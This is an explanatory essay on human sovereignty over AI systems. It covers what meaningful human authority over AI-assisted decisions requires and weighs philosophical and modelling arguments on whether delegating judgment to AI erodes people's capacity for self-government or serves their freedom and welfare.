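# Human sovereignty over AI systems: what it requires and whether it conflicts with efficiency

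## What human sovereignty over AI means

Human sovereignty over AI is the ideal that people, individually and collectively, should govern their own lives and institutions even when machines can judge better or faster. People have it when they hold final, effective and legitimate authority over the decisions that machines help to make. They can still delegate many tasks to machines. Someone can let software calculate her taxes or book her train and still run her own life, and a ministry can let software sort its mail. The disputes are about weightier decisions, such as a medical treatment or a benefit claim, and about the habit of accepting a conclusion because a machine reached it.

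The concern predates computers. Kant wrote in 1784 about people who could use their own understanding but lacked the resolve to do so without another's guidance, and Mill and Tocqueville later argued that free government depends on the judgment of ordinary citizens. AI has changed the scale of the concern. According to Konigsberg's *Cognitive Sovereignty*, over one billion people regularly use conversational systems, and they use them for explanations, arguments and judgments that people until recently had to produce themselves.

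The ideal of human sovereignty over AI appears in current public debate under more than one name. On 16 November 2026, two bodies that advise the European Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. The advisers argue that traditional guard rails no longer suffice. They would let lower-risk uses move quickly but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards wherever a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. They observe that individuals, organisations and societies increasingly depend on AI, and they want policy to safeguard "democratic accountability and human agency". Two weeks later, Will Marshall (2026) wrote in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an opinion essay for TIME,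 that the world is nearing a point where key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines.

### Person, political community, humanity

A promise to protect human agency leaves open whose agency it protects. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary on the European statement, asks whether the promise covers the operator, the overseer, or the person on whom the system acts. Sovereignty raises the same question on a larger scale, and it has three possible holders.

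The first is the individual. Konigsberg defines cognitive sovereignty as a person's capacity to remain the author of how they form their beliefs and judgments. It requires three abilities: noticing when a system is reasoning for them, staying engaged with the evidence and the uncertainty, and telling conclusions they worked out from conclusions they absorbed and approved afterwards. A lawyer who rereads a brief she wrote with AI help and can't say which arguments were hers has lost the third ability, even if every argument is sound.

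A political community can also hold sovereignty, through its laws and offices. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes a "Non-Delegable Core" of governing decisions that no algorithm may legitimately make, however capable it is. The core covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or call for moral judgment in context. For each of these decisions, the proposal requires a human to be present in the act of deciding and accountable for the decision. It also requires continuous monitoring of the decisions taken together, because a pattern of unfairness may not show in any single case.

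Marshall seems to have in mind humanity as a whole as the holder of sovereignty. This holder is the hardest to define, because no parliament represents all of humanity and no one can sign on its behalf. Its sovereignty is perhaps easiest to describe as a limit on what machines may take over. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) lets machines take over execution, verification and routine decisions, while people or institutions keep the authority to set and revise the purposes this work serves.

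One holder can be sovereign while another is not. A government might keep tight control of its AI systems and use them to steer citizens who never find out. Conversely, millions of savers might each choose, freely and sensibly, to follow the same financial model, and the country would then have handed the direction of its capital to that model without anyone having decided to do so. (Relational accounts of autonomy, which make the recognition of other people part of it, blur the line between person and community from the start.)

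### Authority and power

In 2020 Apple and Google built the software interface that Covid contact-tracing apps needed to work across both companies' phones. Its design prevented public health authorities from building central databases of infections. Britain and Germany accepted these terms after their own efforts ran into difficulty, but France refused them and built its own app. Roberts (2024), in *Digital sovereignty and artificial intelligence*, uses the episode to show that defining sovereignty as control accounts for the companies getting their way in some countries but leaves open whether they were entitled to.

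Roberts therefore defines sovereignty as authority, or legitimate control. Control is legitimate when the people it affects consent to it, and Roberts names two sources of consent. Input legitimacy comes from a say in the decision, for instance through elections or through real transparency and accountability. Output legitimacy comes from results that meet public needs. The large technology companies, which Roberts calls "quasi-sovereigns", have a great deal of control over AI but little input legitimacy and doubtful output legitimacy. Users click through terms of service because they lack a good alternative, which is weaker than endorsing the company's authority. Some of the people affected are not users at all. When a police force buys prediction software, for example, the people the software profiles have no part in the purchase.

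Roberts writes about companies, but the distinction also applies to AI systems. An AI system that made excellent decisions could claim output legitimacy at most, and Roberts regards output as a contested basis because it is hard to measure and open to manipulation. By the same distinction, if a handful of executives directed every powerful AI system, humans would be in control but humanity would not be sovereign in the sense used here. A critic can fairly reply that this assumes its conclusion in the definition, and that a system that reliably served people would need no further authorization. Roberts does not settle that objection. He offers the two kinds of legitimacy as a way to compare claims in context and does not give a formula for choosing between them.

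Governments also speak of "sovereign AI" and "technological sovereignty", by which they usually mean national control of the layers that computing depends on, from chips and data centres to the models themselves. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, warned in September that Europe's drive to expand its cloud and AI capacity could deepen its dependence on foreign companies unless public money supports European providers (EESC, 2026). The Ethics Advice Mechanism statement also uses "technological sovereignty" in this national sense. National control is separate from human control over decisions. Whether a country owns its chips or rents foreign models, it can have people decide who receives a disability benefit or leave that to an unsupervised model.

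The two senses are connected because national control can be a means to human sovereignty. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes an army in which an officer approves strikes, but an outside supplier determines which options the officer sees, how the model behaves and where its limits lie. According to the paper, an army may still use foreign models extensively if it keeps control of functions such as task routing, logs and final approval.

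### Options, agency and autonomy

Having options is the most familiar part of freedom. Agency is the ability to achieve one's aims, whoever set them. Autonomy means using one's own judgment to set the standards for weighing one's options. People often treat the three as the same thing, and this usually does little harm. But with an AI adviser, a person can have some of them without the others.

An employee must choose one of forty pension funds and has an AI adviser on her phone. If she ignores the adviser, she can still choose any fund, but she doesn't understand the fee tables and picks one that will leave her short of money at seventy. She has every option but little agency. If she instead takes the fund the adviser ranks highest by expected balance at retirement, she still has every option and will probably end up richer. She has more agency, but she hasn't exercised her autonomy, because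 the firm behind the adviser chose how to rank the funds. If she had thought about it, she might have preferred a smaller, steadier pension, or refused to own shares in arms manufacturers.

She can also have autonomy without agency. She may know exactly what she wants, steady returns and no arms shares, but have no way to find a fund that fits. And if she tells the adviser to hide every fund that holds arms shares, she exercises her autonomy by reducing her own options.

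*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) describes a dilemma about relying on AI. Modern life presents more choices, with higher stakes, than people can handle unaided, so those who refuse AI help risk losing agency by becoming ineffective. Those who accept it risk losing autonomy by letting their priorities come from somewhere else, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". Koralus argues that neither agency nor autonomy is enough without the other.

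Koralus also uses a pension as an example. An employer enrols all staff in a retirement plan and lets anyone leave, yet some people stay only because they never read the form. Forcing everyone to answer does not fully remove the influence, since people choose differently depending on whether they are asked what to accept or what to reject. Koralus does not conclude that defaults are wrong, since nobody has the attention to treat every choice as an open question, and adds that framing effects are harder to find than popular books suggest. Koralus objects to the scale of the influence and to who controls it. An employer's form is one influence among many, while a single AI system could frame nearly every choice a person makes. Cass Sunstein's "choice engines", AI systems that steer people toward better choices, leave every option open but could still reduce autonomy.

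Engineers call machines "autonomous" when they can operate without outside control. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, call this functional autonomy and attribute it to bees and robot vacuum cleaners. Human autonomy also requires the ability to assess reasons, weigh the value of new ends and resist an impulse. Machines, they wrote, reason about means to ends that programmers supply. Whether that is still true of the newest systems is debatable, but the definition of human autonomy does not depend on it. Even if a machine could weigh ends very well, its doing so would not make a person's choice her own.

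### From using a tool to full automation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea vehicles remotely to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as produce text. The levels are defined by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

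Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with a single request to help understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. As an operator, the user plans the research and does the reading, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises on demand. As a collaborator, she edits a plan that the agent has drafted, splits the work with it and can take over any part. As a consultant, she comments on work that the agent plans and carries out, and she can pause it but may have no way to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a risky step, and an observer watches. The model and its tools stay the same throughout. Their main point is that autonomy is a design decision, so even a very capable agent can be designed to ask before each action.

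The same label can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five roles with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, on which the "consultant" is the machine, which responds when a human invokes it. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the human, whom the machine asks for preferences while it works. So it helps to ask directly who draws the conclusion. The table shows who does so in the pension case.

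| Rung | What happens | Who draws the conclusion | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a tool | The program works out fees and projected balances for funds the saver has picked out | The saver | The saver |
| Consulting | The program recommends a fund with reasons, and she weighs them against her own | The saver | The saver |
| Deferring | The program recommends a fund, and she takes it because the program recommended it | The machine | The saver |
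| Full automation | The program selects the fund, moves the money and later changes the fund | The machine | The machine |

When a person moves from consulting an AI to deferring to it, the AI takes over inference, the step from reasons to a conclusion. This happens one level before the machine does anything by itself. An observer cannot see the change, because a saver who weighs the reasons looks at the same screen and presses the same button as one who does not. A scale that grades a product's design therefore cannot measure the difference. A cautious design does not prevent the change either. *Defining AI Agents* lists over-reliance as a risk even at Level 1, the lowest level of machine autonomy at which Morris and colleagues place any AI.

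The line is not sharp. A calculator also draws conclusions about sums, and nobody thinks less of a saver for using one. Konigsberg puts the boundary at the point where a system stops providing information, prompts or alternatives for the person to work through and starts forming the judgment. That makes the calculator acceptable but leaves some cases unclear, such as an adviser that gives honest reasons but selects which ones to show. Another is well-founded deference, where the saver has checked the adviser's record over ten years and decided to trust it. She has concluded for herself that the adviser is reliable, but has let the machine conclude that this fund suits her. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether the first conclusion is enough to make the second hers.

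### What the ideal requires

Human sovereignty over AI requires a right to decide, but that right secures little on its own, as a hypothetical case in DG Humana shows. A clerk in a housing office oversees a tool that ranks applicants. Each name comes with a one-line reason, and she may move anyone up or down. She has forty minutes to review two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. She cannot see what the ranking left out or how the program arrived at its reasons. She has the authority to decide, but the commentary suggests that in practice she may be "witnessing".

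She lacks three further things. The first is the ability to judge, which takes skill as well as time. Laitinen and Sahlgren treat the capacity for self-government as a potential that upbringing and exercise develop, so a society can grant people the right to decide and still fail to prepare them to use it. The second is access to the reasons for the ranking, in enough detail that she could disagree with them. The third is the power to refuse the ranking, or to undo its effects once she sees a mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which addresses catastrophic risk, sets out nearly the same requirements for reviewers: information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse or stop an action. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) extends human authority to a system's goals. A clerk who may correct the ranking but had no part in deciding what it ranks for has authority only over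 its outputs. If the supplier made that decision, the same is true of the applicants' elected representatives.

*AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, turns several of these requirements into one working rule. The system may queue cases for human review, but it may not reject anyone on its own. A human judges the cases, has a veto, and can check the reasons for any decision because the model's weights are directly readable. The rule is deliberately lopsided, guarding against a machine turning away someone in need but doing less about delay. If aid runs out before the reviewer reaches the bottom of the queue, the people left there are in effect rejected, though nobody decided to reject them. *AllotNet* does not present human oversight as a guarantee, and it cites research on how oversight policies fail.

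Reversal also depends on timing. The saver can leave a bad fund at any time, but she cannot get back the fifteen years in which it underperformed. The European advisers' extra caution about deployments that are difficult to reverse therefore makes sense. If nobody can undo a decision, control over it depends entirely on meeting the other three requirements beforehand.

### Two kinds of efficiency

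Meeting these requirements takes time and money, and it sometimes produces worse decisions. Roberts similarly says that democratic procedures for governing technology may be less efficient or lead to poorer outcomes. But "efficient" can mean two things, and the conflict with sovereignty differs depending on which is meant.

Static efficiency is the best result obtainable now from existing knowledge and skill. By this standard, the saver should follow the adviser if it picks better funds than she does. Dynamic efficiency is the best run of results over time, which includes maintaining the skill and knowledge that later results depend on. A farmer who eats the seed corn is well fed this winter but has nothing to plant in spring. Koralus uses the same image to argue that a society's means of adapting matter more than what they have produced so far. Science is the leading example, because its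 value lies less in its current findings than in the continuous, decentralized checking that keeps them reliable.

Pensions illustrate how a good default could leave people unprepared when conditions change. For much of the twentieth century, many employees in Europe and the United States could expect a final-salary pension, and accepting what the employer offered without much thought was a good strategy. Then the financial environment changed, reforms followed, and the same strategy became a bad one. Koralus suggests that the old schemes, by sparing people the planning, had probably left them less able to cope with the change. Today's defaults could also become bad strategies. They favour index funds, which hold a slice of the whole market, and some economists worry about financial stability if most savings end up there. Koralus presents these as possibilities and measures none of them.

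Keeping decisions with humans is not necessarily better for dynamic efficiency, though. An AI adviser might spot a change in pension law years before its users would have, and they might spend the hours it saves them learning something more useful than fund fees. The result depends on whether people who delegate lose the skill to judge and whether anyone will need that skill later, which are both questions of fact. Anyone who agrees with Laitinen and Sahlgren that self-rule is valuable in itself, as well as for what it produces, has a reason to keep some decisions even if both answers favour delegation, but would then have to say how large a loss is worth accepting.

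## The argument that delegating inference weakens self-government

The main argument against delegating inference does not depend on machines making mistakes. It applies even when an AI system gives better advice than its users could work out for themselves, and in some versions the danger grows as the advice improves. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. People keep the capacity to judge only by exercising it.
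2. A person who adopts a machine's conclusion without weighing the reasons does not exercise that capacity.
3. People need the capacity in order to govern themselves, both in their own lives and as citizens.
4. So people who delegate enough of their inference will keep the right to decide but lose the ability to use it well.

The argument is about the total effect of delegating inference over many years, not any single act. A saver who once takes the pension fund that an adviser ranks highest loses almost nothing. The premises do not specify how much delegation is enough to weaken self-government. All three premises are older than computers, and the writers who first defended them were thinking of books, doctors, customs and governments.

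### Kant, Mill and Tocqueville

In his 1784 essay "An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?", Kant described immaturity as self-incurred when people lack only the courage to use their own understanding without direction from someone else. He imagined a person who says "I need not think, if only I can pay" and relies on a book for understanding, a spiritual adviser for a conscience and a doctor to choose a diet.

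Kant blamed this dependence on laziness and cowardice, and on guardians who warn people against walking alone. But he added that someone who has never had the chance to try is "really unable for the time being" to use his own understanding. He thought people who tried would learn to walk alone after a few falls. Individuals would rarely manage this by themselves, but a public free to argue in print would slowly learn to think for itself. He still wanted people to obey. An officer must carry out an order on duty but may criticise it afterwards as a writer. Kant would therefore presumably allow a good deal of deference at work, as long as people could openly dispute whatever they deferred to. But he held that a man may put off his own enlightenment for a while but may not renounce it for later generations.

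The claim about exercise comes mainly from John Stuart Mill. Chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859) gives three reasons why people should not simply follow custom, even though it stores up the experience of others. First, that experience may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. Second, a custom that suits most people may not suit a particular person. Third, following even a good and suitable custom merely because it is the custom develops none of a person's faculties. Perception, judgment and moral preference, like muscles, are "improved only by being used". Mill adds that people who adopt an opinion without finding its grounds convincing will probably weaken their own reason. An AI system that knew enough about the world and its user could meet the first two objections, but not the third.

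Mill wanted the young to learn the results of human experience, and he granted that customs have some claim to deference because they are evidence of what that experience has taught. But he objected to people who follow without interpreting. He also imagined machines that could build houses, try cases and even say prayers, and thought it would be a considerable loss to exchange the people of his day for them. A reader can reject this claim about what people are worth and still accept that judgment weakens when it isn't used.

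The political part of the argument comes from Tocqueville's *Democracy in America*. He feared a power that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild", which would see to citizens' security and pleasures and keep them in perpetual childhood. Citizens would elect this power and console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians. Tocqueville doubted this could last, because people who have given up the habit of governing themselves will choose their governors badly.

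Tocqueville also held that freedom may be more necessary in small matters than in great ones. Small matters come up every day, so people who must always submit in them gradually stop exercising their will. If he was right, schemes such as the "Non-Delegable Core", which reserve the gravest decisions for humans, have a problem, because people who had handed over all the routine decisions would be out of practice when they faced the grave ones. Tocqueville's remedies included local bodies of private citizens, voluntary associations, a free press and strong courts. He valued them as protection against the state, but the local bodies and associations would also give people regular practice in deciding things together.

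### Dependence built from sound decisions

Kant's immature person is lazy or timid, but the user of a good AI system need not be either. In Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* (2026), Brendan McCord draws on Mill and Tocqueville to criticize Cass Sunstein's choice engines. He describes a woman who asks a well-designed engine which car to buy and accepts its recommendation. She probably gets a better car, but she hasn't weighed the trade-offs or asked herself what she wants from a car. The effect is trivial if she does this once. McCord worries about her doing it for every significant choice over a decade.

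McCord calls the process a ratchet. The more the engine outperforms her, the more rational it is for her to defer to it. But deferring means she practises less, which widens the gap. She can opt out at any time, but she gradually loses the skill that would make opting out worthwhile.

The essay also describes a change in her standards, which McCord calls "constitutional drift". A choice engine is meant to recommend what she would choose if she were well informed and free of bias, so it has to treat some of her inclinations as biases and others as real preferences. Her later preferences then form partly in response to its recommendations, until the two match. She could remain very good at comparing cars while using standards she took from the engine. Practice in comparing cars would not help with this drift unless it included questioning those standards.

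One further worry is that someone used to deferring to an honest engine would find it hard to notice when its owner starts using it against her. Another is that people who already have strong habits of deliberation may treat the engines as tools while others defer to them, which would concentrate the capacity for self-rule in those who had most of it to begin with. McCord cites some early experiments in support, but the ten-year decline is a prediction.

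Thomas Smith, a law professor at the University of San Diego, takes up the same hard case in his essay *The Death of Judgment?*, outlined in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). Smith accepts that deferring to a machine is often rational when its advice is reliably better than one's own. But the effects add up over a career, especially in institutions that require a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation. The housing clerk with twelve seconds for each name, for example, will soon move very few applicants if she must write a paragraph for each one she moves and nothing for those she leaves in place. Smith concludes that Kant's diagnosis does not fit, because the dependence comes from a series of individually sound decisions. Telling people to be braver will not cure it, so institutions would have to be designed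 to preserve judgment.

This counts more against Kant's motto than against the rest of his essay. Kant also described people who had become truly unable to judge through disuse, and his remedy, a public with the freedom to argue, was also institutional. But he compared learning to judge with learning to walk, and thought it would involve only a few falls. Someone who sets aside a better adviser in order to practice makes worse decisions, and if she is deciding for other people, they suffer the consequences.

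### The ratchet in numbers

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how much accuracy a person might lose by delegating decisions. An insurance assessor decides 100 claims a year, each either valid or invalid. An AI system gets 95% right, and she gets 85% right, which is the best she can do. Her accuracy falls by 4 percentage points in each year that she decides no claims herself, until it reaches 55%, slightly better than tossing a coin. Each claim she decides herself adds back a fifth of a point, up to her maximum of 85%.

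On any single claim she should defer. Deciding it herself makes an error 10 percentage points more likely, and the fifth of a point of skill she would gain is no use to her if she is going to defer on the next claim as well. The same reasoning applies to the next claim, and to all the others. This is what happens if she follows it:

| Years of deferring | Her accuracy if she decides alone | The machine's lead | Errors in 100 claims if she defers | Errors in 100 claims if she decides alone |
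|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 10 points | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 73% | 22 points | 5 | 27 |
| 5 | 65% | 30 points | 5 | 35 |
| 8 | 55% | 40 points | 5 | 45 |

After eight years, the case for deferring is four times as strong as it was at the start because she has kept deferring. This ratchet does not by itself lead to a bad outcome. The insurer has had five errors a year instead of fifteen, and if the machine keeps working and only accuracy matters, deferring every time was the right policy as well as the right choice on each occasion.

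The assessor's lack of practice leads to extra errors if the machine fails. Suppose that in the ninth year fraudsters change their methods, and for a year the machine does no better than chance, though experienced people can still spot a false claim. If the assessor takes the work back, she makes 45 errors that year, while a colleague who had kept in practice would make 15.

To keep her accuracy at 85%, she would have had to decide 20 claims a year herself, since 20 claims restore the 4 points. She would get three of them wrong where the machine would get one wrong, so practice adds two errors a year. The bad year adds 30 errors, as many as fifteen ordinary years of practice. Once her skill has hit bottom, practice would have prevented more errors than it caused if the machine fails more often than about one year in sixteen. Recovering a lost skill adds many more errors than maintaining it.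 At 55%, deciding 20 claims a year only keeps her at 55%. Deciding half of all the claims would bring her back to 85% in five years but add about 70 errors. She could practice without adding errors by reaching her own verdict first and then sending out the machine's answer wherever the two differ, though this takes time.

The assessor must also notice that the machine has failed. If she and the machine make mistakes independently, a practised assessor who checks 20 claims will disagree with the machine on about four in a normal year and about ten in the bad year. An assessor whose accuracy has fallen to 55% will disagree with it on about nine in a normal year and about ten in the bad year, so she could hardly tell whether it was working.

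An insurer that uses a machine to assess claims might not need staff who can judge claims themselves. If investigators eventually find out which claims were false, anyone can keep a record of the machine's errors. But in some decisions nobody ever learns the right answer, or people disagree about what would count as one, as when a council decides which family most deserves a flat. Human judgment is then the only check on the machine, so the argument is much stronger for housing than for weather forecasts.

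Better machines make practice harder to justify. With a machine that is 99% accurate, the assessor's 20 claims would add 2.8 errors a year instead of two, and failures would presumably be rarer too. Smith similarly expects the benefits of preserving judgment to become harder to measure as machines improve.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, express a similar feedback loop as a pair of equations. They write θ for a person's skill, from 0 to 1, p for the share of tasks she delegates, and θₐ for the skill of the AI:

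rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is what she learns from her mistakes on tasks she does herself, and Δpθ is what she forgets by delegating, where Δ sets how strongly she forgets. In the second, the squared terms measure how badly she and the AI perform. She delegates more whenever her own result is worse than the AI's, and κ sets how fast she shifts. The factors in front keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

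If a person delegates a fixed share p of her tasks, her skill settles at a single level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ at 2, someone who always delegates 30% ends up with about 54% of full skill. If the share responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with total delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each, so two people who begin with almost the same skill and habits can reach opposite outcomes. A more capable AI shifts the boundary so that more people lose their skill, and it can prolong the period in which delegation appears to help.

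Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out less skilled than the AI will eventually perform worse with it than she would have without it. They assume that a person who works unaided keeps improving toward perfection, and so eventually overtakes an AI whose skill stays fixed below that. The insurance assessor can never get past 85%, so she never overtakes the AI. The theorem suits a student who would one day have surpassed the AI better than it suits most people using a system that is already beyond them. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to describe the general pattern and have not fitted it to measured human behaviour. In a variant where people learn by studying the AI's output, they keep some skill even when they delegate everything.

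One remedy they examine is for people to cut back on AI faster when they see themselves outperforming it. This would change nothing for the assessor, because on average she never outperforms it. Another is to make delegating less attractive, for instance through extra friction or a reward for practice. This can work for her, but only if the disincentive outweighs the machine's lead, which grows the longer she waits.

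Practising on twenty claims in a hundred would not be enough for every worker. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that chooses how engaged to keep a worker in a task that AI can do. She learns partly by working independently when the AI cannot be relied on, so she needs more engagement to stay skilled when the AI fails less often. If she learns and forgets at equal rates, the equations imply that she needs an engagement level of about 83% when the AI fails in one case in five, and about 95% when it fails in one case in twenty. The assessor needs far less because she can practise on any claim she likes.

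### What counts as exercise

The claim that people keep judgment only by exercising it applies both to the adult who loses a skill and to the child who never acquires it. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, considers the loss of an existing skill relatively easy to detect and, in principle, to repair, because assessments reveal the decline and the trainee can resume the practice that AI displaced. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier performance for comparison. Calculators illustrate the difference. According to *Brainrot* (2026), they do little or no harm to the abilities of adults who already know the arithmetic, but that does not show how they affect a child who has yet to learn it.

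Surveys that link heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking cannot show whether skills decline, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out. People who think less critically may use AI more.

The meaning of "judgment" is also unclear. Mill compared it to a muscle, but exercising one muscle does not strengthen all the others. If judgment is a collection of separate skills, an assessor who stops assessing claims will get worse at assessing them but may vote as sensibly as before. The argument about citizenship requires something more general, perhaps a habit of asking for reasons, that people carry from one part of life to another and lose when they stop using it. Tocqueville believed that submission in small affairs spreads to large ones in this way. This is plausible, and much of the argument depends on it, but neither he nor McCord demonstrates it.

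Delegating one task can also let people exercise their minds on another. Cosmos Institute's *A World Unobserved* agrees with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead that civilisation advances by increasing the number of things people can do without thinking about them. The essay accepts satellite navigation, even though long-term users lose the ability to build mental maps, because navigation is a task. It objects to offloading the capacity to decide what to believe. The sign of this is that a person reads a summary, adopts its conclusion and later cannot say what would change her mind.

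Among the programmers and students covered in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), those who delegated their work wholesale to AI lost conceptual understanding, but some other ways of working with AI preserved learning. So the premise that delegating inference deprives people of practice in reasoning holds when they defer to AI, but often fails when they only consult it.

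Delegation also saves time, which can build other kinds of judgment, but only if people spend it on questions they do not also delegate. An assessor who no longer checks receipts could spend her afternoons asking whether the company's rules treat its customers fairly, which has more to do with self-government, but the same system will answer that question too if she asks. People are likely to keep such questions for themselves if machines take over a few fields, and much less likely to in McCord's case, where an engine advises on every significant choice.

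Employers face a similar problem with routine work. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), as AI agents take over most of it, people increasingly step in only for unusual cases and critical failures, without the hands-on experience that would prepare them. Beginners may lose the narrow tasks they used to learn from. The paper's remedies include having systems assign tasks partly according to what people need to learn and requiring experts to explain their judgments in detail, both of which would slow some of the work.

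### Which skills self-government needs

People have given up countless skills without becoming less free. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, tries to separate the skills that matter by imagining a machine that carries out any specified task flawlessly but has no authority over purposes. Much human practice would then be obsolete, as grinding grain and using logarithm tables already are. Yao lists five capacities that would still be necessary:

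- setting and revising goals
- giving reasons for a result
- contesting a result
- refusing or redesigning an arrangement that does harm
- taking part in the shared practices where people learn to do all this

Yao calls the erosion of these capacities "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from ordinary loss of skill. Capacity dissolution can occur while the output gets better, as with a student who hands in a fluent essay but cannot explain its main claim. To decide whether an exercise is obsolete, Yao would ask whether it was only a way to get a product or also taught people what counts as evidence and when to resist a result.

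This makes the argument narrower and more believable. The insurance assessor can forget the price of roof tiles, as long as she can still see that a rule about roofs makes no sense. But the two kinds of knowledge may be hard to separate. Yao's own example is a physician who no longer does every calculation by hand but must still notice when a number is clinically implausible. It would take experiments to find out how many calculations a physician has to work through to acquire that sense, and Yao's conceptual analysis does not try to answer this question.

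### Doctors and books

Kant's list of guardians includes a book and a doctor. If the argument is a reason to reject AI advisers, it also seems to be a reason to reject libraries and medicine, and almost nobody would accept that conclusion.

Relying on books is easier to reconcile with self-government because a reader usually still has to find the right passage and work out whether it applies to her. Mill wanted people to do this interpreting for themselves. An AI system can do it for them. A doctor often does too, and a patient who takes a prescription on trust defers as completely as the saver who takes the top-ranked fund. But the doctor is still exercising judgment, so the skill survives in someone who can teach it and whom other doctors can correct. If the doctor also defers to a machine, the patient sees no difference, but there may be nobody left who could tell whether the advice was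 good.

Yao thinks self-government does not require everyone to understand everything. Citizens delegate lawmaking to representatives and still govern themselves, provided they can understand, criticise and replace them. With AI systems, enough of this capacity must likewise survive among the people a system affects, among intermediaries such as doctors and caseworkers, and in the wider public. A few remaining experts would not be enough if most affected people had no usable way to get reasons or a remedy.

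The knowledge of a whole society may also depend on its members' efforts to learn. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) build a model in which good personal advice reduces those efforts. General knowledge can eventually disappear if people cut their effort sharply enough and the advice is accurate enough, even though everyone still receives high-quality advice. Welfare in the model peaks at an intermediate level of accuracy, and better ways of pooling what people learn make a collapse less likely. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts whose lives do not overlap, so it has no older people who could pass on what they know. Robbins argues that including them would change the results about stability. The collapse concerns knowledge that humans generate, so AI systems that make their own discoveries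 would further weaken the conclusion.

The comparison with doctors does not extend to decisions that no profession can make for a person. An oncologist can know far more than a patient about the odds of an operation, and the patient loses little by relying on that knowledge. But whether three more months of life are worth spending in hospital depends on what she cares about. If she has let others settle such questions for most of her life, her doctors' skill will not make up for her lack of practice in answering them.

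## The case that good delegation serves freedom and welfare

Defenders of delegation can accept that a patient should decide for herself what three more months of life are worth, but they would say that most decisions are different. Someone who wants to find an address or retire with enough money usually cares more about getting the right answer than about working it out alone. If another source is more reliable than her own judgment, following it gets her more of what she wants and leaves her time for questions she would rather think about.

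### Raz's two conditions

The best-known version of this view comes from legal philosophy and concerns governments. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people under it. To be legitimate, it has to meet two main conditions.

The first is the normal justification thesis. *The Service Conception* says that a person must conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway if she intends to be guided by the authority's commands than if she does not. For example, a cook already has a reason not to poison her customers. If she will make fewer of them ill by following the food safety rules than by judging food by its smell, the rules meet this condition for her. They might not meet it for a cook trained in microbiology, who might prevent as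 much illness using her own judgment.

The second is the independence condition, which limits authority to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse clearly falls outside that limit. Even if a matchmaker had an excellent record, many people would accept a somewhat higher risk of choosing badly in order to choose for themselves.

Raz also holds that a legitimate directive pre-empts a person's own reasoning, meaning that it replaces her judgment on the matter instead of being one more reason to weigh. If the cook reads the rules but goes by smell whenever the two disagree, her customers are no safer than if she had relied on smell alone.

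An AI pension adviser can meet both conditions for part of a saver's decision. She has her own reasons for wanting money at seventy, and the adviser meets the first condition if its picks serve those reasons better than hers would. Most people would also happily let it compare fees over forty years, but many savers would rather decide for themselves whether to own shares in arms manufacturers. The two conditions therefore suggest dividing the decision, so that she rules out the arms makers and the adviser ranks the remaining funds.

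Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's test to state decisions. Cyr distinguishes a theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from a practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A model that estimates fund returns is at most a theoretical authority. A benefits office that holds claimants to a model's verdict treats the model as a practical authority, and it is doubtful that accuracy is enough to make it one. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, objects to Raz that superior judgment does not give anyone a right to direct other people. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that if authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, and AI systems lack it, they can only behave as if they had authority, like a small girl who issues orders to older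 siblings who may play along but have no obligation to obey.

These objections apply much more strongly to machines that give orders than to machines that give advice. A saver, for example, can have excellent reasons to follow a program's advice even though the program has no authority over her.

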